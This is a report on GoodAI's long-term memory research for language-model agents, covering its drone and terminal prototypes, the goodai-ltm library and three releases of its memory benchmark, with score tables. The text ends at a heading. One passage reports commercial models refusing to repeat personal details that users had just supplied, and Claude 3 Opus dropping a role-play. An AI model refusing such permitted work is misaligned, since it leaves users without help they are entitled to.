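# GoodAI's long-term memory research for language-model agents and the Charlie Mnemonic assistant

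## How GoodAI came to build language-model agents with memory, 2021 to 2023

GoodAI is a research company in Prague that works towards general artificial intelligence, meaning software that could learn any task a person can. In 2023 and 2024 it used language models to build agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, and gave them a memory that lasts beyond a single conversation. This work produced a software library, a benchmark for testing such memory, and an open-source personal assistant named Charlie Mnemonic.

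Marek Rosa, a programmer and game developer, founded GoodAI. He put $10 million of his own money into the company in 2014, after the success of Space Engineers, a video game from his studio Keen Software House (Rosa, 2023, *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents*). Before turning to language models, GoodAI worked on Badger, a design in which many copies of one small module learn by exchanging messages. In 2017 it also ran the Gradual Learning challenge, a public contest for programs that reuse old skills to learn new ones.

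### Why a language model forgets

A language model is a program, trained on text, that produces a reply to the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and in ordinary use nothing a user types changes them. A chat program creates the appearance of memory by sending the earlier messages along with each new one. This works until the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take as input at one time. The program must then drop or shorten something, usually the oldest messages, and the model can no longer use what was removed.

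One remedy is to store the text outside the model and send back only the relevant part. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store for relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. Keyword search fails when the question and the stored note use different words, so many systems search by embedding instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate, smaller model computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. When all embeddings are vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings u and v equals 2 − 2(u·v), so the nearest stored text is the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with the question's embedding, which is quick to compute.

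GoodAI illustrates its library with an agent that holds two notes: the user's birthday is 10 February, and the agent should address the user as "boss". The user then writes that today is 10 February, an important date, and asks for a reminder of why. The question doesn't contain the word "birthday", but it is close enough in meaning to the first note that an embedding search has a good chance of finding that note. The second note is harder to find because it applies to every reply but resembles hardly any question, so a similarity search over thousands of notes could easily miss it.

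GoodAI's larger aim was continual learning, which means gaining knowledge and skills from new experience while keeping and using earlier ones. GoodAI's *Long-Term Memory* describes memory systems as a way both to extend the context window and to achieve continual learning. When the model's weights are fixed, anything the agent learns has to be stored in the memory system. GoodAI calls the ability to recall and use past information long-term memory (LTM). An LTM agent is a language model combined with a system that provides this ability.

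### From game characters to general-purpose agents

GoodAI says it turned to language-model agents in 2021 with AI People, a sandbox game, now closed, in which a language model controlled the characters. The date comes from the company's own recollection and agrees with Rosa (2024), who wrote in April 2024 that the team had settled on model-driven characters about three years earlier, after numerous prototypes. The 2021 characters did not necessarily have long-term memory. As late as December 2024, GoodAI's *AI People* (2024) presented it as a new feature to stop characters from forgetting what they were doing or what a player had just told them. The safer reading is that GoodAI began working on agents in 2021 and that its memory work became public in 2023.

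GoodAI presented its agents as general-purpose on 19 July 2023 in *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents*, which Rosa also posted on his blog. The post describes an agent that starts from a personality a designer has written in plain text. Software passes the agent's observations and recent events to the model, which generates what such a character would do, and the software translates the reply into an action the game allows. To reach a larger goal, the agent plans directly with the game's basic actions if they are enough. Otherwise it splits the goal into shorter tasks, and keeps splitting those until each consists of basic actions. The agent sets a new goal when it finishes a task and revises its plan when the plan fails.

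The memory in this design is a vector database, a store that programs search by embedding. It holds conversations, thoughts, plans, actions, observations and skills, and retrieval depends on context, recency, importance and relevance. Relevance alone may not be enough, because a quarrel from yesterday and one from last year may match a question equally well.

GoodAI named the four factors but gave no formula for combining them. *Generative Agents*, a paper published three months earlier by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, included one. The paper described 25 model-driven characters living in a small sandbox town. Each memory's score combined recency, which decayed with every hour of game time; importance, which the model rated from 1 to 10; and relevance, the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. GoodAI's list is the same except that it adds "context". GoodAI's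 architecture was in line with 2023 research and not obviously ahead of it.

GoodAI acknowledged that slight changes in a prompt could alter the output considerably, that the model sometimes produced irrelevant or nonsensical text, and that the context window still limited how complex a scene the agent could handle.

### Two prototypes of August 2023

HALLM, the first of two prototypes that GoodAI showed the following month, had no long-term memory. It acts through a Python terminal, where a programmer types a line of code and sees the result before typing the next. GoodAI's *HALLM* (24 August 2023) describes the problems the team was trying to fix. Models tuned as chat assistants tended to answer at once even when a task needed several steps, rarely asked for missing information, and invented results when they should have waited for real ones. According to the code repository, GoodAI's *HALLM*,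 the team chose a terminal because models are familiar with Python and because people at a terminal work step by step, by trial and error.

HALLM prompts the model to write code that looks like a terminal session, and software runs the lines one at a time. As soon as a line produces any output, whether printed text or an error message, the software stops, discards the lines the model had written after it, and sends the output back to the model. The model wrote those later lines by guessing what the earlier one would return, so discarding them makes it continue from the actual result. The agent can question the user through Python's input function and hand back control with a command named done. In one video, HALLM asks the user to suggest a topic for a haiku. In another, it works out how to use an unfamiliar software object and recovers from errors along the way. HALLM kept what it learned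 only as long as the information fit in the context window.

A week later, GoodAI's *LLM Agent taught to control drones* (2023) presented a successor with both working and long-term memory. The terminal was now one stage in a chain. An earlier stage retrieved memories, the terminal stage used them to act, and other stages wrote new memories or saved the terminal session. Each stage could prompt the model separately, so the agent could do things that a single call to the model could not, such as finding and summarising old memories.

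The agent began with no knowledge of the drone's API, the commands other software can use to control it. GoodAI's staff first dictated the exact address and form of each request. The agent then flew a square, followed by a circle with a 50-metre radius around the drone's position, though the staff still had to specify which type of command to use for the circle. In the most elaborate lesson, the staff flew the drone to four points, told the agent to remember each by name, and had it search the area between them in zigzag corridors 10 metres wide. GoodAI encouraged the agent to save what it had learned as reusable Python functions, so part of its memory consisted of working code.

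The flights were demonstrations rather than controlled tests. GoodAI published videos, some sped up four or sixteen times, without a count of attempts and failures or a comparison with a model that had no added memory system. The company also wrote that the agent could manage contradictory and outdated memories, but the flights barely tested this. They also do not show how much the long-term store contributed, since in a short lesson the instructions may still have been in the context window when the agent needed them.

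### The goodai-ltm library

GoodAI released the memory component as a separate open-source Python library, goodai-ltm, which makes it easier to judge. RepositoryStats' *GoodAI / goodai-ltm*, a third-party statistics page, lists the repository as created on 18 April 2023, three months before the July announcement. That is the best available date for the library's start, although the first installable package may have come later. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates the last package release to 19 February 2024.

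GoodAI explains storage with a short game dialogue in which Jake Morales suggests that Archie team up with him and Isaac Coax, perhaps to find a plan to distract Lucas Fern, and Archie agrees. The library converts the text into 49 tokens and splits them into five overlapping chunks. Each chunk repeats roughly the second half of the one before, so a phrase cut off at one boundary may appear whole in the next chunk. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of, for example, 768 numbers. The library stores the lists in a vector database and the tokens in a queue. In GoodAI's sample configuration, the queue holds up to 10,000 chunks of 30 tokens, or at most 300,000 tokens.

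To retrieve text, the library embeds the query, finds the closest stored embeddings and decodes their chunks. It can then add text from the neighbouring chunks, which helps with a query about the dialogue such as "What does Jake propose?" The chunk that contains the whole plan to distract Lucas Fern does not include Jake's name and ends with the label "Archie:", so a model given only this chunk might attribute the plan to the wrong man.

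The library can rerank results between search and expansion, though this step is off by default. Embedding search is fast because the library computes the embeddings of stored passages in advance, but this means the embeddings can't take the question into account. Reranking uses a matching model that takes the question and one passage together and estimates the probability that they belong together. This is slower because the model has to run on each pair at query time, so the library applies it only to a shortlist. The length of the shortlist is the number of memories requested multiplied by a reranking factor. The factor is 8 in the sample settings in GoodAI's later documentation, so for a request for 3 memories, the library examines 24 chunks and returns the best 3. It can't return a relevant chunk that the first search ranked 25th or lower.

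Some of GoodAI's own embedding models store three or even five embeddings for each passage. A single list of numbers has to compress everything in a passage into one position, and Jake's lines are at once an invitation, a plan and a mention of three people. Several embeddings take more storage, but they can capture different aspects of the text, and a query needs to be close to only one of them to find the passage.

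GoodAI published retrieval scores with an early version of the library. It built its evaluation from three public datasets: QReCC (questions from conversations), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning), and MS MARCO (drawn from web searches). The table gives the accuracy, in percent, when the system may return three results.

| Embedding model | Numbers stored per chunk | QReCC | StrategyQA | MS MARCO |
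|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | 67.09 | 68.00 | 73.10 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 (best outside model) | 768 | 74.95 | 79.75 | 75.00 |
| GoodAI em-MiniLM-p3-01 (three embeddings) | 1,152 | 72.87 | 78.00 | 73.38 |
| GoodAI em-distilroberta-p1-01 (one embedding) | 768 | 77.67 | 83.25 | 79.78 |
| GoodAI em-distilroberta-p3-01 (three embeddings) | 2,304 | 78.33 | 86.55 | 79.51 |

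GoodAI's two larger models beat every outside model in the comparison, including OpenAI's by a wide margin. Extra embeddings helped less consistently. Going from one to three tripled the storage and added 3.3 points on StrategyQA, less than one point on QReCC and nothing on MS MARCO. GoodAI made the single-embedding version its default. Reranking helped weak models most. For a small outside model, a reranking factor of 2 raised the StrategyQA score from 73.90 to 86.00, and increasing the factor to 5 added less than a point. GoodAI had found no reranker that consistently improved its best embedding models.

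The company tested its own products on the short passages and conversational queries it had designed them for, so the margins might be smaller on other text. The same early version of the library also listed retrieval weighted by recency and importance among its future plans. Either the game agents of July 2023 did that weighting in other code, or the announcement described a feature the library did not yet have.

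By its last version, the library included a ready-made conversational agent with a memory of past exchanges and a separate knowledge base. Retrieval scores are a poor measure of how well such an agent answers. If a user mentions an address in March and a new one in June, a good search returns both, and the model still has to identify the current one. In *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, Castillo, Davidson and colleagues (2024) set out to test whole agents on such problems over very long conversations.

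## The long-term memory benchmark and its three releases, February to April 2024

GoodAI built the benchmark first for its own use. Castillo and colleagues recall that the team often tried several solutions to one problem and could not tell which was best, because the results looked much the same. Most existing tests measured either the language model's own abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, or a single technique, such as searching a vector database. GoodAI expected to replace its techniques often and wanted a test that would outlast them, so the benchmark does not depend on how an agent works internally. The agent only has to converse in written English and send one reply to each message. A person can also take the test through an interface that GoodAI supplies.

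Many memory tests of the time were variants of the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one sentence in a long document, gives a model the whole document and asks for the hidden fact. GoodAI kept the word "needle" for any message containing information relevant to a later question. But most of its tests have several needles spread through a long conversation, and a later one may cancel an earlier one. The agent has to combine them into a consistent, current picture, a skill GoodAI calls information integration.

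### A shopping list in a long conversation

*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), the later conference paper on the benchmark, gives the example of a shopping-list test. A program playing the user asks the agent to add 2 carrots to a list, then 2 steaks, and later to remove 1 carrot. Between these messages, called needles, the agent receives messages from other tasks, in which the user gives a new name, tells a joke or mentions preferring a different colour. GoodAI calls this interleaving. It saves money because the messages that separate one test's needles also serve as needles and questions in other tests. It also forces the agent to switch between subjects, as people do in real conversations.

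At the end, the program requests the current shopping list in JSON, a text format that software can read. The correct answer is 1 carrot and 2 steaks. No single message contains it, so the agent has to find all three updates and apply them in order. If its memory system misses the removal, the agent will report 2 carrots. The score is the average of three parts, which reflect how many items the agent returned, how many were correct and whether it invented any. The agent scores zero if software can't read its answer as JSON.

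A test's memory span is the length of conversation, in tokens, from the first needle to the question, which includes everything needed to answer it. If 10,000 tokens of other conversation follow each of the three shopping messages, the span is at least 30,000 tokens. A plain model with a context window of 8,000 tokens would no longer have any of the three messages in context when it had to answer.

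Other tests have their own scoring rules. In the name-list test, the user goes by several names in turn, then asks the agent for all of them. In the published version, the score is the number of correct names divided by the number expected or the number given, whichever is larger. An agent that lists all five correct names plus three from an earlier test therefore scores 5/8, or 0.625. When answers vary too much for simple rules, OpenAI's GPT-4 turbo helps grade them.

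### What the scenarios test

Most scenarios need more than one skill. The table groups the main ones by the skill each tests most directly.

| Main skill | Scenario | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Colours | Name the user's latest favourite colour after several changes |
| Recall | Delayed recall | Answer ten questions about ten facts from a fictional world |
| Handling conflicting information | Name list | List every name the user has gone by |
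| Information integration | Shopping list | Report the list after all additions and removals |
| Information integration | Spy meeting | Work out a time, a place and an object from three cryptic messages |
| Information integration | Restaurant | Order from a menu, notice a wrong dish and remember the drink |
| Memory for when things happened | Jokes | Repeat the joke told a given number of hours and minutes ago |
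| Spatial memory | Locations directions | Give a route through a town described one place at a time |
| Memory for future actions | Prospective memory | Add a quotation to a specified later reply |
| Memory for future actions | Trigger response | Reply with a set phrase whenever the user writes a trigger phrase |
| Reasoning about others' beliefs | Sally-Anne | Say where someone will look for an object moved in their absence |
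| Understanding a long story | ChapterBreak | Choose the true start of the next chapter from six options |

A scheduler chooses the next message. It continues with one test until that test ends or has to wait for time to pass or for the conversation to reach a certain point. It then resumes another waiting test if one is ready, and starts a new test only if none is. It never runs two tests together if their messages could interfere, as two shopping lists would. In the published version, a name-list test with five names sends the first name at once, the others when the conversation has covered 18%, 36%, 54% and 72% of the memory span, and the question at 90%.

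Sometimes no test can continue. If one is waiting for time to pass, the scheduler can move the computer's clock forward, which uses no tokens. The benchmark can then place jokes hours apart without waiting hours, provided the agent reads the time from the same computer. Otherwise, the scheduler sends filler, which in the published version is a batch of trivia questions with their answers, and asks the agent to extract the answers. GoodAI made the filler a small task because agents in its prototypes tended to disengage when given long passages with nothing to do, and then failed questions they should have been able to answer.

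### Release 1: two memory agents against long context windows

The first release, on 9 February 2024, had ten scenarios with three tests each. GoodAI divided the 30 tests into three conversations and wiped each agent's memory between them. It ran the set twice, first with at least 1,000 tokens between the messages of a test and then with at least 10,000. Conversations averaged about 13,000 to 14,000 tokens in the easier version and 112,000 to 115,000 in the harder one.

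GoodAI entered two agents of its own. Both used GPT-4 turbo and were limited to about 8,000 tokens of input, although the model could take 128,000. LTMAgent1 used an early version of GoodAI's memory system, which stored and searched overlapping chunks much as the goodai-ltm library does. It expanded each retrieved chunk to at least 96 tokens, continuing to the nearest line break. It then added these excerpts to the model's input in chronological order, each with a timestamp, using up to half of the available space.

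LTMAgent1 also called the model an extra time to write search queries for the memory and maintain a scratchpad, a short JSON record of facts the user might expect the agent to track. The queries help when the user's message does not resemble the stored text. The scratchpad helps with facts that change. For example, the agent can rewrite a shopping list after each update instead of reconstructing it at the end. LTMAgent2 used the same overlapping chunks and expanded excerpts but not the generated queries or the scratchpad, which made it faster and cheaper.

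With 1,000 tokens between messages, LTMAgent1 scored higher than GPT-4 turbo using its full context window. Even the version of LTMAgent1 limited to 4,096 tokens of input did so, finishing one point behind the 8,192-token version. Part of this lead came from the jokes scenario, which involves a question about a particular time. GoodAI did not tell the plain models when each message had arrived, so they could only guess.

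GoodAI's summary gives the result from the harder version. With 10,000 tokens between messages, GoodAI's agents performed 13% better than GPT-4 turbo with the full 128,000-token window, at less than 16% of the cost. Each conversation still fitted into GPT-4 turbo's window, so the model had all the information but failed to use some of it. Missing timestamps can't explain LTMAgent1's lead here, because it failed all three jokes tests and made up a joke in one of them. The margin is uncertain because it rests on 30 tests and some scenarios were worth more points than others.

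GoodAI's agents cost less to run than plain models because they read fewer tokens per reply. A plain model receives all the earlier messages with each new one, so over a conversation of 113,000 tokens with evenly spaced messages, it reads about 56,000 tokens per reply on average, seven times the limit for GoodAI's agents. The agents' extra calls for queries and the scratchpad reduce the saving and take time. In the easier version of the benchmark, LTMAgent1 took three times as long as the plain GPT models.

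LTMAgent2 finished three points behind LTMAgent1 in the easier version and one point behind in the harder one. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the scratchpad mattered less than they had expected, and suggested that timestamps and chronological order might contribute most. Their experiment could not establish either claim. The two agents differed in both the queries and the scratchpad, so the effects could have offset each other, and GoodAI reported no results for an agent without the timestamps and ordering.

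Anthropic's Claude 2.1, a plain model with a 200,000-token context window, did worse than GPT-4 turbo. In the harder version, it missed whole blocks of facts and confused characters from the Sally-Anne stories with names the user had given. Its run was less comparable with the others because interruptions in access to the model stretched the conversation to 424,275 tokens.

### Why MemGPT failed

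MemGPT, a memory agent from another research group, performed poorly and was very expensive to run. GoodAI's agents have passive memory, meaning software reads from and writes to the store in a fixed cycle around each reply. MemGPT's memory is active, so the model decides when to search or change it and does so by calling functions. A small core memory stays in the model's input. The model has to search for anything held outside it, in an archive for documents and long-running events or a record of past messages. It also has to call a function to send a message to the user.

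Castillo and colleagues gave three reasons for the failure. The instructions and examples that explain these functions took about 2,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the 8,192 available. Every search or update required another call to GPT-4 and left more text in the input. When the input filled up, MemGPT removed old messages, sometimes including the examples of the model sending a message, and the model then stopped using that function.

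Most of MemGPT's failures were therefore empty replies. GoodAI tried limiting incoming messages to 300 tokens so that MemGPT could remove text in smaller pieces, but this did not help and cost more. The result shows that MemGPT, as GoodAI ran it, was unreliable with a small context window. It is much weaker evidence of how well the system stored and found information, since an agent that retrieves the right fact but sends no reply also scores zero.

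### Release 2: asking an agent to forget

GoodAI published the second release on 22 March 2024. GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024) explains that this release replaced the separate conversations with a single one and stopped wiping the agents' memories. Before repeating a scenario, the program now told the agent to forget or disregard the previous test. Scores on the shopping-list and name-list tests fell steeply for both of GoodAI's agents, although only the specific content of these tests had changed.

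A passive memory stores a request to forget as one more message and deletes nothing. Suppose the user adds carrots to a shopping list, tells the agent to forget the list, and then starts a new one with eggs. A search for the current shopping list will probably find both the carrots and the eggs, since both messages are about shopping lists. It may well miss the request to forget, and then nothing in the retrieved messages shows that the carrots should be left out. LTMAgent1 could avoid this error by recording the request in its scratchpad, but LTMAgent2 had to happen to retrieve the request and then work out which memories it cancelled.

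The opposite error occurred in one delayed-recall test, when LTMAgent2 retrieved a request to forget along with the facts it needed, applied the request to those facts and refused to answer. Plain models had trouble even when the request was still in their input. In the 1,000-token version, Claude 3 Opus, the successor to Claude 2.1, got the first name-list test right but included names from earlier tests in its later answers. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues later attributed the difficulty to the need to work through the messages in sequence, because each request changes the status of everything before it.

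GoodAI concluded that agents need a way to resolve outdated memories, ideally without deleting them, because a user may later ask about the past. The problem still has few dedicated tests. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which introduces the Memora benchmark, finds that most memory benchmarks measure fact retrieval and place little emphasis on frequent changes. The MemoryAgentBench benchmark has a separate category for selective forgetting. According to *CMI-Mem* (2026), scores in that category do not measure memory alone, because the expected answers are deliberately false and a model may retrieve the right memory but answer from its training knowledge instead. GoodAI's name and shopping tests largely avoid this complication, because a model has no prior knowledge of an invented user's name or groceries.

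### New tests and faulty ones

The second release added the spy-meeting, ChapterBreak and restaurant scenarios, for a total of 13. It also introduced dynamic tests, which are small programs that choose each message based on the agent's replies, unlike static tests, which follow a fixed script. In the restaurant scenario, the program plays a waiter who reports that the chosen dish is unavailable, takes a new order and brings something else. The agent earns points for ordering from the menu, noticing the mistake and later remembering its drink.

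GoodAI went through the results test by test and found many faults in its own work:

- No agent passed the prospective-memory test, and the replies showed that the agents did not understand the instructions.
- The trigger-response test was too easy and used one of its examples twice.
- One instruction-recall question asked for "the final step after" step 8 and expected step 10, while most models answered step 9.
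- In a Sally-Anne test, the program rejected "porch" because it expected "treasure chest", although the chest was in the porch.
- A GPT model that graded the town directions sometimes accepted wrong routes. GoodAI replaced it with a program that follows the directions and checks where they end.
- GPT-3.5, which interpreted the agents' restaurant orders, sometimes divided them into incomprehensible pieces.

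The scores also depended on how readily a model answered. A newer version of GPT-4 turbo often refused to repeat personal information the user had just supplied, so it failed 5 of the 13 scenarios. GoodAI's agents gained 4.5 points when the team switched them back to the older version.

Claude 3 Opus had the highest score. GoodAI reported that its own agents reached 92% of Claude's performance at 6% of the cost, mostly because they used 8,000 tokens of input where Claude could use 200,000. GoodAI's agents also ran on a different model, GPT-4 turbo, so the comparison is good evidence that the combination of model and memory system was cheap for its score, but not of how much the memory system contributed. GoodAI wrote that pairing Claude with the same memory system would be useful.

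### Release 3: comparable scores and an unexplained rise

That pairing came with the third release, which Rosa (2024) announced on 24 April in *GoodAI LTM Benchmark v3 Released*. GoodAI's *A Standardization Release* describes a change in scoring that affects how to read the earlier percentages. Previously, a complex test could be worth only a few points, while several copies of a simple test could together be worth many more. In the third release, every test scores between 0 and 1. GoodAI averages the tests within each scenario, so each scenario contributes at most one point to the total. It also reports the standard deviation to show how consistent an agent is.

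The release also made difficulty easier to set. Earlier versions fixed the minimum distance between messages, so adding needles to a test also lengthened its memory span. Users now set a maximum span for all tests and, separately, the number of needles in most scenarios. The scheduler spreads each test over at least 90% of that span and tries not to exceed it. A model whose context window is larger than the span will usually have all the relevant information in its input.

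GoodAI ran identical tests at spans of 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. It chose these lengths with the context windows of GPT-4 turbo (128,000) and Claude 3 Opus (200,000) in mind. The team expected the plain models to do better while everything fitted into their windows and then to decline. It expected the LTM agents to start lower but hold steady. The plain models' scores fell as the span grew, and the LTM agents' scores also fell overall, but more slowly.

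A test can span many tokens without requiring a long memory. In the colours test, only the latest colour matters, and that message comes shortly before the question, so agents solved it easily at every length. In the 500,000-token run, Claude 3 Opus repeated the whole shopping list after each change, which kept a current copy within its context window. This was a sensible approach, but it meant the model did not have to recall the original messages from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

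The LTM agents scored higher at 200,000 tokens than at 120,000, which surprised the team. GoodAI said it did not know why, but suggested that with more space between needles, a stored chunk is more likely to contain only one of them, so its embedding represents that needle more precisely. The needles of a single test are already thousands of tokens apart at 120,000, so the crowding would have to involve different tests, whose messages can follow each other directly. The hypothesis also does not easily explain why scores fell again at 500,000 tokens, where the needles were even further apart. Chance is a simpler explanation. Even for the later published version, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran each scenario only three times per configuration in most cases, a number they called "not very reliable".

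## The NeurIPS 2024 paper and how its findings stand after later research

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted GoodAI's paper for its 2024 Datasets and Benchmarks track. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues tested nine plain models and six memory agents on 11 scenarios, with three repetitions of each. Acceptance means that reviewers judged the work fit to publish, but it does not show that anyone outside GoodAI reproduced the scores.

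Every agent first took the tests one at a time, with nothing in between. It then took them in interleaved conversations with memory spans of 2,000, 32,000, 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. The team reused the same test definitions and changed only the span. The experiment cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours.

Four of the memory agents each paired a different model with GoodAI's memory system, which used generated search queries and a scratchpad, like LTMAgent1.

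The table gives selected scores for these 2024 models. The maximum is 11 points, except in the 2k run, where it is 10 because ChapterBreak is left out. Its stories are longer than 2,000 tokens.

| Agent | Input limit (tokens) | Isolated | 2k (of 10) | 32k | 120k | 200k | 500k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 16,384 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65,536 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
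| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B + GoodAI's memory | 8,000 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini + GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
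| Claude 3 Opus + GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini + MemGPT | 16,384 to 40,000 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini + MemoryBank | 16,384 to 60,000 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

To estimate how much a total could vary, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues randomly picked one of the three results for each scenario, added the picks together and repeated this 1,000 times. For agents that scored more than a few points, the standard deviation was usually between 0.5 and 1.3. A gap of less than a point between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The three repetitions use different content, so the spread reflects differences in test difficulty as well as the consistency of the agent. The team spent its remaining budget on second runs for some agents, mainly those with high and close scores.

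### How much task switching lowers the scores

According to the paper's abstract, models do well on single tasks but struggle when the benchmark interleaves them. Llama 3 70B dropped most sharply, from 8.2 points in isolation to 1.9 in the 2k run. But GPT-3.5 turbo and Mixtral 8x22B scored slightly higher in the 2k run than in isolation, even though the 2k run had one scenario fewer. Interleaving did these two models no visible harm, but both increases are within a standard deviation, so they don't show that it helped.

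Interleaving may not be the main reason for Llama 3's fall either. In the 2k run, its results totalled 5.2 points out of 10 on the first repetition of each scenario, but only 0.2 on the second and 0.2 on the third. The tasks alternated from the start, so something else must have gone wrong as the conversation grew. The whole conversation probably outgrew the model's 8,000-token window, although each test's span fitted easily. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also observed that models imitate their own earlier replies, including reluctant ones, so a few bad answers could have led to more. With GoodAI's memory system, which selects what goes into each input, the same model scored 6.9.

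The loss was moderate for most other agents. Conference slides by Castillo-Bolado and colleagues show the average score falling from 7.87 in isolation to 6.07 in the 2k run. These figures match the averages for the eleven agents with either a long context window or a memory system. Part of the loss arises because the 2k run left out the ChapterBreak scenario. GPT-4o-mini solved all three ChapterBreak tests in isolation, so its loss shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.2 when only the ten scenarios common to both runs are counted. Applying the same correction to every agent gives an average loss of about 1.5 points. The paper's conclusion gives 1.5 as the maximum, although several agents lost more.

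GoodAI's *Discover the LTM Benchmark at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) goes further and describes interleaving as the factor that affected the scores most. But the averages show a larger drop from length than from task switching. They fell from 72% of the maximum in isolation to 61% in the 2k run, and then to 30% at 500,000 tokens.

### When external memory helped

GoodAI's memory system was most useful when the conversation was too long for the model's context window. At 500,000 tokens, it raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 3.4 to 4.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.4 to 4.7. At 120,000 tokens, which still fit in Claude's window, Claude scored 7.4 without the memory system and 5.7 with it. Claude also scored higher without it at 32,000 tokens. A memory system selects only a small part of the conversation, so the model can't use any message it leaves out, while a plain model with a large enough window has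 access to the whole conversation.

The changeover did not always come exactly at the limit of a model's context window. GPT-4o-mini still led its memory-assisted version at 200,000 tokens, well beyond its window of 128,000, though by only 0.6 points. Mixtral 8x22B scored zero at 32,000 tokens, even though its window was about twice that size.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of a million tokens, scored highest of all agents at both 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. The paper claims that models with short windows and a memory system do as well as or better than models with larger windows. At 500,000 tokens, this holds against Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's models, but not against Gemini. The team did not test Gemini with a memory system, so the results don't show whether one would have raised its score.

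Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suggest that a short input combined with external memory may have a "focusing" effect on the model. If so, memory should help even when the whole conversation fits in the model's context. Llama 3's results in the 2k run are the best evidence for this, but Claude's results at 32,000 and 120,000 tokens are evidence against it. A more practical finding is that Llama 3 with GoodAI's memory scored 4.8 at 500,000 tokens while reading at most 8,000 at a time. Claude with the same memory scored about the same with a much larger input budget, and plain Claude scored well below both.

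As in the first release, the jokes test favoured GoodAI's memory agents because plain models received no timestamps. In isolation, Claude with memory passed all three jokes tests and plain Claude passed one. This difference more than accounts for the 0.4-point lead of Claude with memory in isolation. At 500,000 tokens, Claude with memory failed all three, so timestamps did not contribute to its lead at that length.

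### Three memory systems on one model

The paper compares GoodAI's system with MemGPT and MemoryBank, all running GPT-4o-mini. MemoryBank's developers designed it for companionship and psychological support. It stores conversations and their summaries in chronological order, along with a summary of the user, and searches them automatically before each reply. It also imitates human forgetting, which may suit a companion better than an agent that must recall exact lists.

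GoodAI's system scored higher than MemGPT and MemoryBank at every span, though its lead over MemGPT shrank from 2.4 points at 32,000 tokens to 0.6 at 200,000. Plain GPT-4o-mini also scored higher than both in isolation and at every span up to 200,000 tokens. Adding either system made the model worse until the conversation was several times longer than the model's context window. Late in the conversation, MemGPT and MemoryBank also retrieved so much text that their inputs grew to about 40,000 and 60,000 tokens respectively, while GoodAI's stayed within 16,384.

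GoodAI tested its own system on its own benchmark, which it had also used to develop the system. The comparison is good evidence that the system suited these tasks, but weaker evidence that it would outperform others on different tasks. Even on this benchmark, MemoryBank was the only agent at 500,000 tokens to pass all three Sally-Anne tests of reasoning about others' beliefs.

### Counting, forgetting and refusing

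In the prospective-memory test, agents most often failed by adding the quotation one reply too early or too late. The test gives no partial credit, so an agent that remembers the quotation but miscounts by one reply scores zero. Models whose input format marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens had the most trouble. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suspected that such tokens are rare in training data.

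Agents also mixed up repetitions, as they had in the second release. In the name-list test, some gave only the names from an earlier round. In a later experiment, GoodAI had models carry out a series of word swaps, and most struggled with more than two in a row. This fits the paper's explanation that agents had trouble with requests to forget because models of the time were poor at applying a sequence of changes.

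Commercial models again refused some requests for the user's personal information, apparently because of their safety training. In one restaurant test, Claude 3 Opus was playing the customer. When the waiter said its dish was unavailable, the model dropped the role and explained that it was an AI and could not eat. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues thought models might refuse by default when they fail to locate the information in a long input, in which case some apparent refusals were memory failures.

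In the restaurant test, almost every agent at spans above 32,000 tokens simply thanked the waiter when he brought the wrong dish. The main exception was Llama 3 with GoodAI's memory, which completed the whole scene in 4 of 12 attempts.

This scenario also produced many of the grading errors. GPT-4 turbo, the judge, could mistake a question about a dish for an order, and a wrong verdict ended the test early. The team corrected these cases by hand, adding points based on how the agent had done in its other restaurant tests. This was reasonable, but it meant that people who had built some of the competing agents estimated what an agent would have scored. The published files include the automatic scores, so others can check the changes.

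Some scenarios measured less than their descriptions suggest. Agents usually passed the town-directions test by repeating the original directions almost word for word, which takes recall but no spatial reasoning. ChapterBreak was mostly guesswork for every model except Gemini.

The experiment largely omits continual learning, GoodAI's broader aim. No scenario measures whether learning one task makes a later one easier or damages an earlier skill. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues listed this kind of transfer as future work.

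### Whether newer models still need help

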